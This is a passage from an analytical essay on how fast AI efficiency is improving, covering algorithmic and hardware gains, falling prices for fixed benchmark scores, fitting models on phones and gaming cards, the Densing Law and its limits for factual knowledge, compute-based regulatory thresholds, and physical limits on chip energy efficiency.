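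Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the earlier version of the Gundlach figures to calculate that, for training runs held at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency doubled about every 13 months between 2017 and 2025, compared with about every 7 months for developers whose budgets kept growing. Nearly all of the fixed-size gain came from switching to the Transformer. The smaller changes in the table above together gave a 2.6-fold gain between 2017 and 2023, or one doubling in more than four years.

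For very small training runs, algorithms may even have improved more slowly than chips. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at perhaps 20-fold, compared with 32-fold for a decade of Moore's law. But that is an extremely small run, which one H100 could finish in less than a minute, and the 20-fold figure leaves out gains from better data. A gaming card could perform about 10^20 FLOP in a month, and interpolating between the study's results gives a gain of around 600-fold for a run of that size. People who train models at home have therefore benefited a great deal, but mostly from one invention in 2017.

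A direct comparison also suggests faster progress at modest scale. Nanochat, a small open model, matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 on reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, whereas GPT-2 cost about $43,000. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* divides this 600-fold saving into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from more efficient software and 8-fold from better data. The division is a guess, but the total comes from comparing two trained models, not from extrapolation. Excluding cheaper hardware, the saving is 100-fold in seven years, which means efficiency doubled every year or slightly longer.

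A phone usually runs a model that a company trained in a data centre, where the large-scale gains apply. Slow progress in small training runs is therefore a bigger problem for hobbyists and universities than for phone owners, who depend on how much ability a company can fit into a model with few parameters.

The results support Davidson's point that slower growth in computing would reduce the gains from algorithms too. Developers would also find it harder to discover new methods that help only in large runs.

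Recent methods may depend on scale more than Gundlach and colleagues assumed. Forethought cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture of experts grows with compute. The estimated advantage is 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP in one study and 20-fold at only 10^20 FLOP in the other. But Forethought also cites evidence that filtering out poor training text helps small runs and harms very large ones.

### Estimates of faster progress

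The language model studies described above mainly measured prediction error. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, 2025) measured ability on benchmarks, which also reflects some of the training that follows pretraining. It combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, using the method behind Epoch AI's capabilities index. In this method, a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty, so researchers can compare two models that were never scored on the same benchmark.

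They then assumed that

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where b stands for the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, since models in one generation share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

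The weak point is k, which is estimated from only 12 models. The estimated yearly gain is 4-fold using Llama 2 and 20-fold using Llama 3.1, and the full range runs from no gain to 50-fold. The formula also assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues' experiments contradict. The study includes a caveat about this assumption but had too little data to test it.

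A simpler method gives even higher figures. An analysis posted online in late 2025 tracked the least training compute that any model had needed to reach each of a series of fixed scores on a combined benchmark. The median saving was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted towards the better-documented scores was nearly 60-fold. Its author's best guess was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

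| Study | Yearly gain | Compute needed halves every | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7-fold | 16 months | Image recognition, 2012–2019 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7-fold | 8 months | Prediction error, 2012–2023 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 11 months | Named inventions, at growing compute |
| Patel and Han | 1.6-fold | 18 months | Public recipes and data, small runs |
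| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 5 months | Benchmark ability, leading models |
| Catch-up analysis | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 3 months | Cheapest model to reach a given score |

### Catching up and moving ahead

Much of the spread in the table comes from the difference between reaching a new level of ability and repeating it. The first model to reach a level is often wasteful, because its developer was in a hurry or used a lot of compute. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar ability and about a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that a fivefold gain every month would compound to an absurd 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, in a year. At one score in the catch-up analysis, the fitted gain was 30,000-fold a year. Medians reduce the effect of such cases, but each trend is based on only a handful of models.

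Later developers can also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and was trained with 3% as much compute. That 30-fold saving excludes the compute used to train the teacher, and distillation is of little help in surpassing every existing model. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled from the 6-fold estimate, but the catch-up analysis includes them.

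Newer models also do more work when they answer. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps, which improves their scores without much extra pretraining. In 2025 a Qwen model from Alibaba outscored one released seven and a half months earlier that had taken ten times as much compute to train, but the newer model cost more to run because its answers were much longer. An estimate based only on training compute would count this as a pure saving and leave out the higher running cost.

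Better data explains another part of the difference. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most so-called algorithmic progress has come from better training text, although he sees signs that new algorithms have recently begun to contribute more. Patel and Han's experiments support his argument for small runs. They combined each year's model recipe with each year's public text collection and tested the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Together, the newest recipe and the newest data saved about 15-fold, a third of what they would save if their separate savings of 3.7-fold and 12-fold multiplied. This shortfall suggests that the two gains overlap considerably, or that the results are very noisy, although Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent.

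They also warn that selecting text carefully may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from almost all of it. Most of the newer collections they tested were better selections from the same archive of web pages, and developers can't keep finding better selections in a fixed archive forever.

From these estimates, Epoch AI concludes that algorithmic efficiency improves about 10-fold a year across all stages of training, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold. For the system that is 1,024 times too large, algorithms alone would close the gap in three years at the central figure and in ten years at the low end. The central figure seems reasonable for copying an ability that a leading model already has, but it is too high for someone who has to train at a fixed small scale without a larger model to learn from.

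### Savings from rewriting software

Programmers can also speed up a calculation without reducing the number of operations. In 2020 Charles Leiserson of MIT and his colleagues rewrote a program that multiplies two large matrices so that it ran tens of thousands of times faster. They started with a few lines of Python, a convenient but slow language. The final version used all the processor's cores, kept data in the cache and worked on several numbers with each instruction. It did the same arithmetic as the original, so counting FLOP would show no gain.

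A saving this large is possible only because the first program wasted nearly all of the processor's capacity. If a program runs at 1/50,000 of a chip's peak speed, no rewriting can make it more than 50,000 times faster on that chip. AI developers are already much closer to the limit. In the tests of NVIDIA chips described earlier, the best-fit estimate was that the chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed, so programs limited by arithmetic could run only about 1.5 times faster.

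*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this kind of work might make a hasty first version of a training program 20 times faster, and might still make a program about 3 times faster after many months of improvements. FlashAttention, which organises a Transformer's calculations so that they read memory less often, made some training runs three times faster. Later gains tend to be smaller. In one public contest to train a small model quickly, an update to a standard software library cut training time by 9%.

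This work continues because each new chip or larger cluster needs new software. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips, and utilization falls to 40% because the chips spend longer waiting for each other. If its engineers bring utilization back to 60%, they make the cluster 1.5 times faster. But a forecaster who has already counted the new chips at 60% of their peak speed would count that gain twice by adding it again.

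## The falling price and size of a fixed level of AI ability

Most people rent AI by the token, so they see the combined effect of better chips and better algorithms as a lower price for the same result. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year for five years, halving every three and a quarter months. Their article, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarizes Epoch AI's report *The plunging price of thought*.

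### What a fixed score costs

Epoch AI looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, the hard sciences and games of skill at different dates over the last three years. Its evidence for the two years before that is coarser. One benchmark was GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 series could answer 75% of the questions correctly for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold fall in price.

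At the average rate of 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen only 47-fold in 18 months. The price of the exam score probably fell faster because the score was new in January 2025. Just after a model first reaches a level of performance, the price of that level falls 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later it falls 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. The first model to reach a level is also often inefficient, as the experiments on training efficiency showed, so the easiest savings come early.

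A forecaster who extends the first few months of a price drop will therefore greatly overestimate the later fall. At the initial rate of 66% a quarter, the price would fall 5,600-fold in two years. If the rate instead slows evenly to 32% a quarter over that time, the price falls about 350-fold. A further thousandfold fall would take about 2.7 years at the average rate and about 4.5 years at 32% a quarter, assuming that the rate doesn't drop again.

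The pace also depends on the task. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics problems and 7- to 10-fold for game-based puzzles.

### Where the savings came from

Chip performance per dollar has recently risen 49% a year, which accounts for only about a sixth of the price halvings in Epoch AI's trend. The rest came from algorithms, software and market forces, whose effects Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate in *The Price of Progress*.

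Gundlach and colleagues collected old price lists from the Internet Archive, covering April 2024 to November 2025, and multiplied each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used on a benchmark. Token counts matter because reasoning models write long answers. If the price per token falls tenfold but a model writes five times as many tokens, the answer costs half as much. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI tracked the price per token and found that it fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the milestone. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of whole answers fell 5- to 10-fold a year, among models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

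To remove the effect of competition, they looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download. Many companies can host such a model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. They divided the price trend for these models by the fall in hardware prices, which left a fall of about 3-fold a year. They attribute this remainder to algorithms in a broad sense that includes better data, distillation and mixture of experts. The remainder also includes any error in the hardware trend and any change in the hosts' profit margins. It is still close to the gain in training efficiency that Ho and colleagues measured by prediction error.

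The price of high scores fell much faster than the price of low ones. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell 31-fold a year for the best-scoring group of models and only 1.7-fold a year for the worst-scoring group. In the middle group, prices of closed models dropped suddenly while those of open models didn't, which suggests that some sellers had simply cut their margins.

The price of using the *best* model has meanwhile risen 3- to 18-fold a year. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the GPQA Diamond exam constant, models improved on it only about half as fast. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* explains that reasoning models do better the more their users spend on running them. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that such costs are a lasting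 burden, because users pay them again with every task. Epoch AI replied that the burden may not last, since the cost of any given level of ability soon falls. This reply is convincing for someone who will still want today's level of ability in two years, but it doesn't help someone who always needs the newest level.

### From a test score to finished work

AI companies have lost a lot of money, and Nils Lehr, a reader of Epoch AI's study, objected that prices fall partly because investors subsidise users. A subsidy that covered a constant share of the cost would not affect the trend, because it would lower every price in the same proportion. Only a growing subsidy would make progress look faster than it is. For the true fall in cost to be 5-fold a year instead of 13-fold, companies that charged the full cost five years ago would now have to charge less than 1% of it. Subsidies may well explain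 a twofold or threefold difference in price, but they can't explain most of a fall this large.

Tuning to benchmarks is harder to rule out. Developers of small, cheap models have good reason to train them on material that resembles popular tests, and buyers whose work differs from those tests will get less ability for their money. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 test of six models on tasks its own staff do. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its capabilities index.

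Another reader pointed out that finished work also requires retries, checks and often a person who approves the result. Suppose one attempt costs a for the AI and c for checking, and succeeds with probability p. The expected cost of a finished task is then

(a + c) / p.

In an invented example, each attempt at a task costs $1 for the AI and $4 for checking, and half of the attempts succeed, so a finished task costs $10. If the AI becomes 13 times cheaper, the cost falls only to $8.15. If the success rate then rises to 90%, it falls to $4.53. Once checking is the larger expense, a more reliable model saves more than a cheaper one. The 13-fold trend is therefore a good guide to the cost of work that a computer can check, such as code with a thorough set of tests, but a poor guide to the cost of work that a lawyer or an engineer has to read.

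### How much memory a model needs

A low price doesn't show that an ability takes up less space. A company can cut prices by serving more users at once from the same huge machine, which is of no help to someone who wants to run the model on a phone. For a phone, the size of the model matters most:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8.

| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits | Holds it at 4 bits |
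|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 3,200 GB | 1,600 GB | 800 GB | Three Rubin chips |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB | One gaming card |
| A small model | 7 billion | 14 GB | 7 GB | 3.5 GB | A phone with plenty of memory |

Running a model takes more memory than storing its parameters. Epoch AI calculated the largest model that fits on NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory that cost under $2,500 in 2025. The key-value cache takes about 7 gigabytes for a text of 8,000 tokens, and other software takes 2. In practice, a 4-bit model uses about 0.54 bytes per parameter instead of 0.5, so the remaining 23 gigabytes hold roughly 40 billion parameters.

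That limit falls when the model's reasoning is longer. Some reasoning models write 20,000 tokens per answer, which increases the cache to about 16 gigabytes and would leave room for only about 25 billion parameters. A small model that makes up for its size with longer reasoning therefore uses some of the memory that its size saved.

Suppose a phone has 6 of its 16 gigabytes of memory free for AI, and the cache and other software use 2 of those 6. The remaining 4 gigabytes hold about 7 billion parameters at 4 bits. If the phone's memory is a single low-power module of the kind described earlier, it delivers about 51 gigabytes a second, enough to read the whole model 13 times. The phone can therefore produce at most 13 tokens a second. That is fast enough for a conversation but slow for an agent that writes 20,000 tokens before it answers, which would take 26 minutes.

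### Quantization and distillation

Quantization means storing each parameter with fewer bits. For example, if a group of parameters ranges from −0.07 to 0.07, a program can record a scale of 0.01 for the group and store each parameter as a whole number from −7 to 7, which fits in 4 bits. A parameter of 0.034 becomes 3, and the chip reads it back as 0.03. Each output of the network is a sum of thousands of parameters multiplied by inputs, so many of the rounding errors cancel out.

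Storing a model's parameters at 4 bits instead of 16 makes it four times smaller with little loss in quality. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, puts the loss at one to three points on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability. One programmer compressed DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, to 80.8 gigabytes, or an average of 2.3 bits per parameter. He stored most of the experts at about 2 bits and the more sensitive parts at 8. As with the number formats on chips, there is little room left for further savings of this kind.

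Distillation reduces the number of parameters instead, by training a small model (the student) on the outputs of a large one (the teacher). In the classic form, the student learns to copy the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. These contain more information than ordinary text, which shows only the token the writer chose. Many developers now simply train the student on the teacher's worked solutions.

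Scores collected by Epoch AI show how much a small model can gain from distillation, which means training it on a larger model's solutions. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from September 2024 scored 47% on GPQA Diamond. Four months later, DeepSeek released a version of a Qwen model of the same size, distilled from its much larger R1 model, which scored 62%. By May 2025, a distilled model with only 8 billion parameters scored 61%. The distilled models also write out long chains of reasoning, so part of their gain comes from using more computation per answer.

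### How far small models trail the leaders

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on one gaming card matched the best models of any size from 6 to 12 months earlier. It drew a trend line through the top scores in each group and measured the average gap between the lines:

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
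| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users' preferences) | 12.4 months |

For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024.

The lag is longest on the only measure based on which of two answers people prefer. We would expect this if developers tune small models to the exams, though people's preferences also depend on style. Epoch AI warns that, because of such tuning, the real lag may be somewhat longer than the measured one.

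Epoch AI's newer comparisons cover open models of any size, most of which are far too big for a gaming card. *Open-weight models* puts them four months behind the best closed models in May 2026, and six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities in October. Models small enough for a gaming card can't be ahead of the best open models, so they lag by at least as much.

The Hugging Face article scores the best open model that ran at a usable speed on the most expensive MacBook Pro. The score rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. Over those two years the laptop's memory became about 50% faster but stayed at 128 gigabytes, so nearly all of the gain came from better models.

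The article describes this as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months. But an index score doesn't measure an amount of intelligence, and at that pace the score would reach 102 by May 2027, which is above the maximum. The article forecasts 75, which doesn't match its own doubling time. Comparing model sizes is more informative. In August 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B needed 63 gigabytes for a score of 33. In April 2026, Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 with 15 gigabytes. The memory needed for a score of at least 33 therefore shrank more than fourfold in under nine months, halving about every four months.

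Models that run on phones are further behind. Tunguz (2026), an investor, reports that Google's Gemma 4 E4B runs on a phone and matches GPT-4o, which came out 23 months earlier. A match on benchmarks is plausible, but it doesn't mean that Gemma 4 E4B stores all the information that GPT-4o did.

### The Densing Law

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) tries to measure how quickly the number of parameters needed for a given level of ability falls. It defines capability density as a model's effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters that a model from a fixed reference family would need to get the same score. A model with 4 billion parameters that scores as well as a reference model with 12 billion has a density of 3.

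Training large reference models would cost too much, and small ones do no better than chance on hard tests. Xiao and colleagues therefore estimated the effective size in two steps:

1. They trained reference models with 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters and fitted a scaling law. It predicts a model's error on the text of correct answers from its size and its amount of training data.
2. They used larger, well-trained models to fit an S-shaped curve that converts this error into a test score.

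To find a model's density, the researchers worked backwards from its score to its error, and then to the size of a reference model that would have the same error after training on a trillion tokens. They divided that size by the model's actual size.

They did this for 29 open models on five benchmarks of knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. Meta's first Llama, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while some models of 2024 reached 3. The highest density at each date followed

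ln(highest density) = A × t + B,

with t in days and A about 0.007, which means a doubling every 3.3 months. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* gives 3.5 months for the later, published version, which covers February 2023 to April 2025. That is 11-fold a year. Better chips add little to this. Xiao and colleagues calculate that the effective size of the largest model that runs on a chip of fixed price doubles every 88 days, compared with about 100 days from density alone.

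If the trend continued, a model with 7 billion parameters would match one with 1.6 trillion after 7.8 doublings, or a little over two years. Three weaknesses make that forecast doubtful, even before considering the kind of ability involved.

The reference curve extends far beyond its data. A density of 3 for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 implies an effective size of 27 billion, more than 30 times the size of the largest reference model trained. The law also follows the highest density at each date, so a single model with an inflated score can raise the line. Xiao and colleagues left out fine-tuned models to limit this problem, but they acknowledge that developers often mix test-like questions into pretraining data too.

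Developers have also achieved much of the increase in density by training models longer, so a smaller model that is cheaper to run isn't necessarily cheaper to make. The first Llama models were trained on up to 1.4 trillion tokens, and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. By the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train, a third more than the 65-billion-parameter model of the first generation. Epoch AI estimates that recent open models use 20 times as much data per parameter as the Chinchilla rule recommends.

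Compressing a finished model usually doesn't raise its density. Xiao and colleagues compared several pruned or distilled models with the larger originals, and only one, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, was denser than its parent. They suspect developers hadn't trained the others for long enough. A compressed model can still be the best one that fits on a phone, but compression alone doesn't seem to explain the Densing Law.

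### Facts don't shrink

Bojie Li argues in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) that the Densing Law holds for skills such as reasoning but not for facts. Li, of the start-up Pine AI, wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. An easy one asks for the capital of Portugal. Harder ones ask when a little-known university opened, or what a computer scientist with few citations works on.

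Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. Li then asked whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size, by fitting

score = β0 + β1 × log10(parameters) + β2 × months

to 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. In this fit β1 was 0.149. If density doubled every 3.5 months, waiting that long would be as good as doubling the number of parameters, which adds 0.301 to the logarithm. The score should then rise by 0.149 × 0.301 / 3.5, or about 0.0129 a month. The observed rise was 0.0013 a month, with a 95% interval from −0.0004 to 0.0033. Over a year, that is about 1.6 percentage points instead of 15.

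The result clearly rules out a doubling every 3.5 months. It doesn't quite prove that factual density is constant, because the top of the interval corresponds to a doubling about every 14 months.

Benjamin and Lawrence reproduced the first version of the study, from April 2026, and found serious faults. About 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and an undocumented scoring rule inflated Li's estimates of the size of closed models. Correcting both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li has since changed the scoring and removed many of the bad questions. But the flat trend over time held in every check Benjamin and Lawrence tried, including comparisons within single developers and model families. They conclude that Li refuted the Densing Law only for obscure facts, which the law was never meant to cover.

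Skills differ from facts in that a rule can replace a long list of cases. There are about 10^20 ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers, and a model could never store all their sums, but the method for adding them takes little space. Better training can produce a shorter method, or one that covers more cases. A university's founding year doesn't follow from any rule, so if about 500 years are plausible, storing the right one takes log2(500), or about 9 bits, however well the model is trained.

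According to experiments that Li cites, a model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At 2 bits, a phone model with 7 billion parameters could hold at most 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes, of facts, and storing that much would leave no room for grammar or reasoning. Li also cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters.

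This capacity also limits quantization. A file with 2.3 bits per parameter can't hold more than 2.3 bits of information per parameter, so a model that had actually stored 3.6 bits per parameter would lose some of its facts when compressed to that size, even if its reasoning survived.

Neither of the usual ways to save computation gets around the problem. Mixture-of-experts models save arithmetic, but the amount of knowledge they store depends mostly on their total number of parameters. Letting models reason before answering raised scores by 2.3 points on average but did not help on the most obscure questions. Qwen3.6 27B and DeepSeek V4 Flash are a point apart on the general index. But if both follow Li's line, the DeepSeek model, which is ten times as large, should answer about 16% more of the questions correctly.

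### Looking things up

A small model doesn't have to store a fact if a program can search the web or a database on the phone and supply the relevant passage. The model then only has to interpret that passage. The database can stay in the phone's storage, which is much larger and cheaper than its fast memory, because the phone reads only a few entries per question rather than the whole database for every token. Li cites work showing that such searches succeed on rare facts that models fail to recall. A phone with a good search tool could probably answer questions like Li's about as well as a far larger model without search.

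Looking things up works less well when the model doesn't know what to search for. A doctor who has read about a rare disease may recognise it from an odd combination of symptoms, while one who hasn't can only search for the symptoms one by one. A problem that draws on dozens of obscure facts requires dozens of searches, and every retrieved passage takes up space in the key-value cache. Web searches also need an internet connection, and someone who has one could often use a large model in a data centre instead.

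The forecast that an ability will fit on a phone in two years is therefore reasonable for skills such as solving equations or following instructions, but too optimistic for broad knowledge. If the amount of knowledge a model can store per parameter is constant, fitting more knowledge on a phone will require more memory, and memory improves far more slowly than algorithms do.

### A task where larger models may do worse

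For some tasks, a smaller model might even be better than a larger one. Tan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Condensing Law of Security Information*, conjecture that models of intermediate size are best at recognising cyberattacks. Large models are good at guessing the intended meaning of damaged text. An attacker may hide a harmful command in a garbled web request, and a model that corrects the garbling may overlook the errors that reveal the attack.

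Tan and colleagues tested the idea on Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the same text. The models' internal representations of normal and malicious requests grew closer together as model size increased, for all eight kinds of attack. They also compared 12 current models on a security benchmark and found that mid-sized models scored best.

This is weak evidence for a law. The twelve models come from different developers and differ in much more than size, and a smaller model with special training in security beat the general ones, so training may matter more than size. The mathematical argument also assumes, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge, that usable information is the product of a model's knowledge of the world and the traces of the attack that survive inside it. The study doesn't contradict Li, because it concerns spotting anomalies, not remembering facts. If the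 conjecture is right, a security filter could run on a small machine without any further doublings of computing efficiency.

### Rules based on training compute

Governments have used training compute as a rough measure of risk because they can estimate it before anyone knows what a model can do. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall below that threshold if McCandlish's account of their training compute is right.

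A fixed compute threshold corresponds to a higher level of ability every year. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model that would have taken 10^25 FLOP to train takes 3.7 × 10^23 after three years. At Epoch AI's central estimate of tenfold a year, it takes 10^22. Training with 10^25 FLOP would occupy nearly 10,000 H100 chips for a month at 40% of their peak speed, while 10^22 would occupy about ten. The faster rate partly reflects distillation, so a developer could achieve it only with access to a stronger model's outputs. Distilled models are a difficult case for a threshold rule because they can acquire abilities from a model above the threshold while their own training compute stays far below it.

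Regulators could lower the threshold to keep up, but the rule would then cover many more developers, most of them harmless, and be harder to enforce. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine how countries could check that nobody is secretly conducting a large training run. Inspectors could ignore data centres too small for such a run, but fewer sites are too small as the compute needed falls. Scher and Thiergart count algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification. They think inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres, since a cheating government could split one run among several.

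Thresholds based on training are also a poor guide to how widely people will use a model. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could simultaneously run 33 million to 171 million copies of leading models as agents, or billions of copies of efficient open models.

A threshold still has some use as an early warning. New abilities have usually appeared first in large, expensive models, so a rule aimed at the biggest training runs gives regulators a chance to examine an ability before it spreads. But Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that the leading models' abilities are likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the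 update, at roughly $1,000 each. If that price followed the average trend, an attack would cost about $77 a year later. A regulator who discovers such an ability in a leading model has perhaps six months to get software makers to release their fixes faster. After that, limits on new training runs can't withdraw the copies that people have already downloaded.

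## How far physics and mathematics allow efficiency to rise

Chipmakers are already working around the nearest physical limits on computing, which concern the size of transistors and the wires between them. Reaching the most distant limits would take more than two centuries of doublings.

### The smallest useful transistor

According to Markov's 2014 review, *Limits on fundamental limits to computation*, the insulating layer inside a transistor was already thin enough to leak current in the early 2000s and was down to about 0.5 nanometres on the "22-nanometre" process. At that thickness, a few missing atoms can change how a transistor behaves.

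Engineers have dealt with most of the leakage by changing the transistor's shape. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculate that if the H100's 80 billion transistors each leaked 10 nanoamperes, a typical figure for the old flat design, they would waste 520 watts, about three quarters of the chip's total power. Measurements of one fin-shaped transistor imply that 80 billion of them would waste only 0.01 watts.

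Wires benefit much less from shrinking than transistors do. Charging and discharging a wire turns C × V² joules into heat, where C is the wire's capacitance and V is the voltage. Capacitance has stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre since at least 2007. Thinner wires have more resistance, which slows the signal, so copper wires can be fast or densely packed but not both. At 0.7 volts, sending one bit along a millimetre of wire takes about 100 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule), however small the transistors at its ends. For comparison, Ho and colleagues put the arithmetic of a 16-bit operation at about 150 femtojoules.

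Epoch AI tried to work out when shrinking will stop making graphics chips faster. Its model, fitted to 1,948 chips from 2006 to 2021, explains nearly all the growth in peak 32-bit speed with two variables, the process size in nanometres and the number of cores. The model extends both trends until each reaches a limit:

- The process size can't fall below 0.7 nanometres, roughly the size of a silicon atom, and probably stops somewhere between that and 3 nanometres.
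- A core can't use far fewer transistors than in the past. The lowest number in the data is 600,000, or about 2.4 million for chips used in machine learning.

The median dates for reaching these limits are 2030 and 2033. Speed then levels off at between 10^14 and 10^15 operations a second.

Chips released since then have roughly followed the model's prediction. NVIDIA's best gaming card performed about 3.6 × 10^13 32-bit operations a second in 2020 and 1.05 × 10^14 in 2025, a doubling every 2.8 years. At that pace, gaming cards would reach the top of the predicted range in about 2034. But the predicted plateau is not a limit for AI chips, because the model leaves out matrix units, which do most of the arithmetic in AI. With those units, the H100 already performed about 10^15 16-bit operations a second in 2022, and Rubin performs four times as many.

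The first of the two limits also has a problem, because it relies on process names, which are no longer measurements. Epoch AI used them because they had closely tracked the smallest dimension of real transistors in the past. In June, IBM (2026) announced a "0.7-nanometre" prototype, which by name is already at the model's hard boundary. The chip is the size of a fingernail and holds nearly 100 billion transistors. If its area is 150 square millimetres, each transistor takes up a square about 39 nanometres wide, which is still far wider than an atom.

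Real dimensions may stop shrinking much sooner, for practical reasons. The industry's 2022 roadmap projected that the spacing between neighbouring gates would fall from 48 nanometres to 38 by 2037. If transistors shrank by the same proportion in both directions, density would rise just 1.6-fold.

### The energy left to save

Even if transistors stop shrinking, chips could still use less energy per operation. Ho and colleagues estimated how far this could go for CMOS, the technology behind nearly all current chips. They counted two costs, switching transistors and charging wires:

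energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²).

For each quantity they chose a range of values that an extremely efficient chip might achieve, assuming 4-bit numbers:

| Quantity | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10^−20 J | 10^−18 J |
| Transistors switched per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
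| Wires charged per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10^−11 F | 2 × 10^−10 F |
| Average wire length | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

The figure of 30 switches comes from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. It needs about 300 transistors, and typically a tenth of them switch at any one time. Real chips have far more transistors per operation because they also need control circuits. The H100 has about 148,000 for every 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle, whereas a 16-bit multiplier alone needs about 4,800.

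Sampling at random from these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. A 16-bit multiplication takes about 16 times as much work as a 4-bit one, so this corresponds to 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10^12 per joule, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. The uncertainty is about a factor of five either way, so a range of 40-fold to 1,000-fold is plausible.

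A 207-fold gain is 7.7 doublings. NVIDIA's B200 has already achieved more than half a doubling, which leaves about seven. At one doubling every two years from 2024, the gains would run out in about 2038, or in about 2042 at 2.6 years per doubling. Shrinking the megawatt machine in the earlier example to a phone takes 18 doublings in operations per joule, so on the central estimate, hardware improvements within present technology would fall about 11 doublings short.

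Energy costs also limit operations per dollar. Ho and colleagues compared an H100's 2023 price of $30,000 with the roughly $3,000 of electricity needed to run it for five years. If future chips were free, an operation would be 11 times cheaper. If they also performed 207 times as many operations per joule, it would be about 2,300 times cheaper. So at constant electricity prices, present technology can provide at most about 11 doublings in operations per dollar beyond the H100, which is just enough for the system that is 1,024 times too expensive, since it needs 10.

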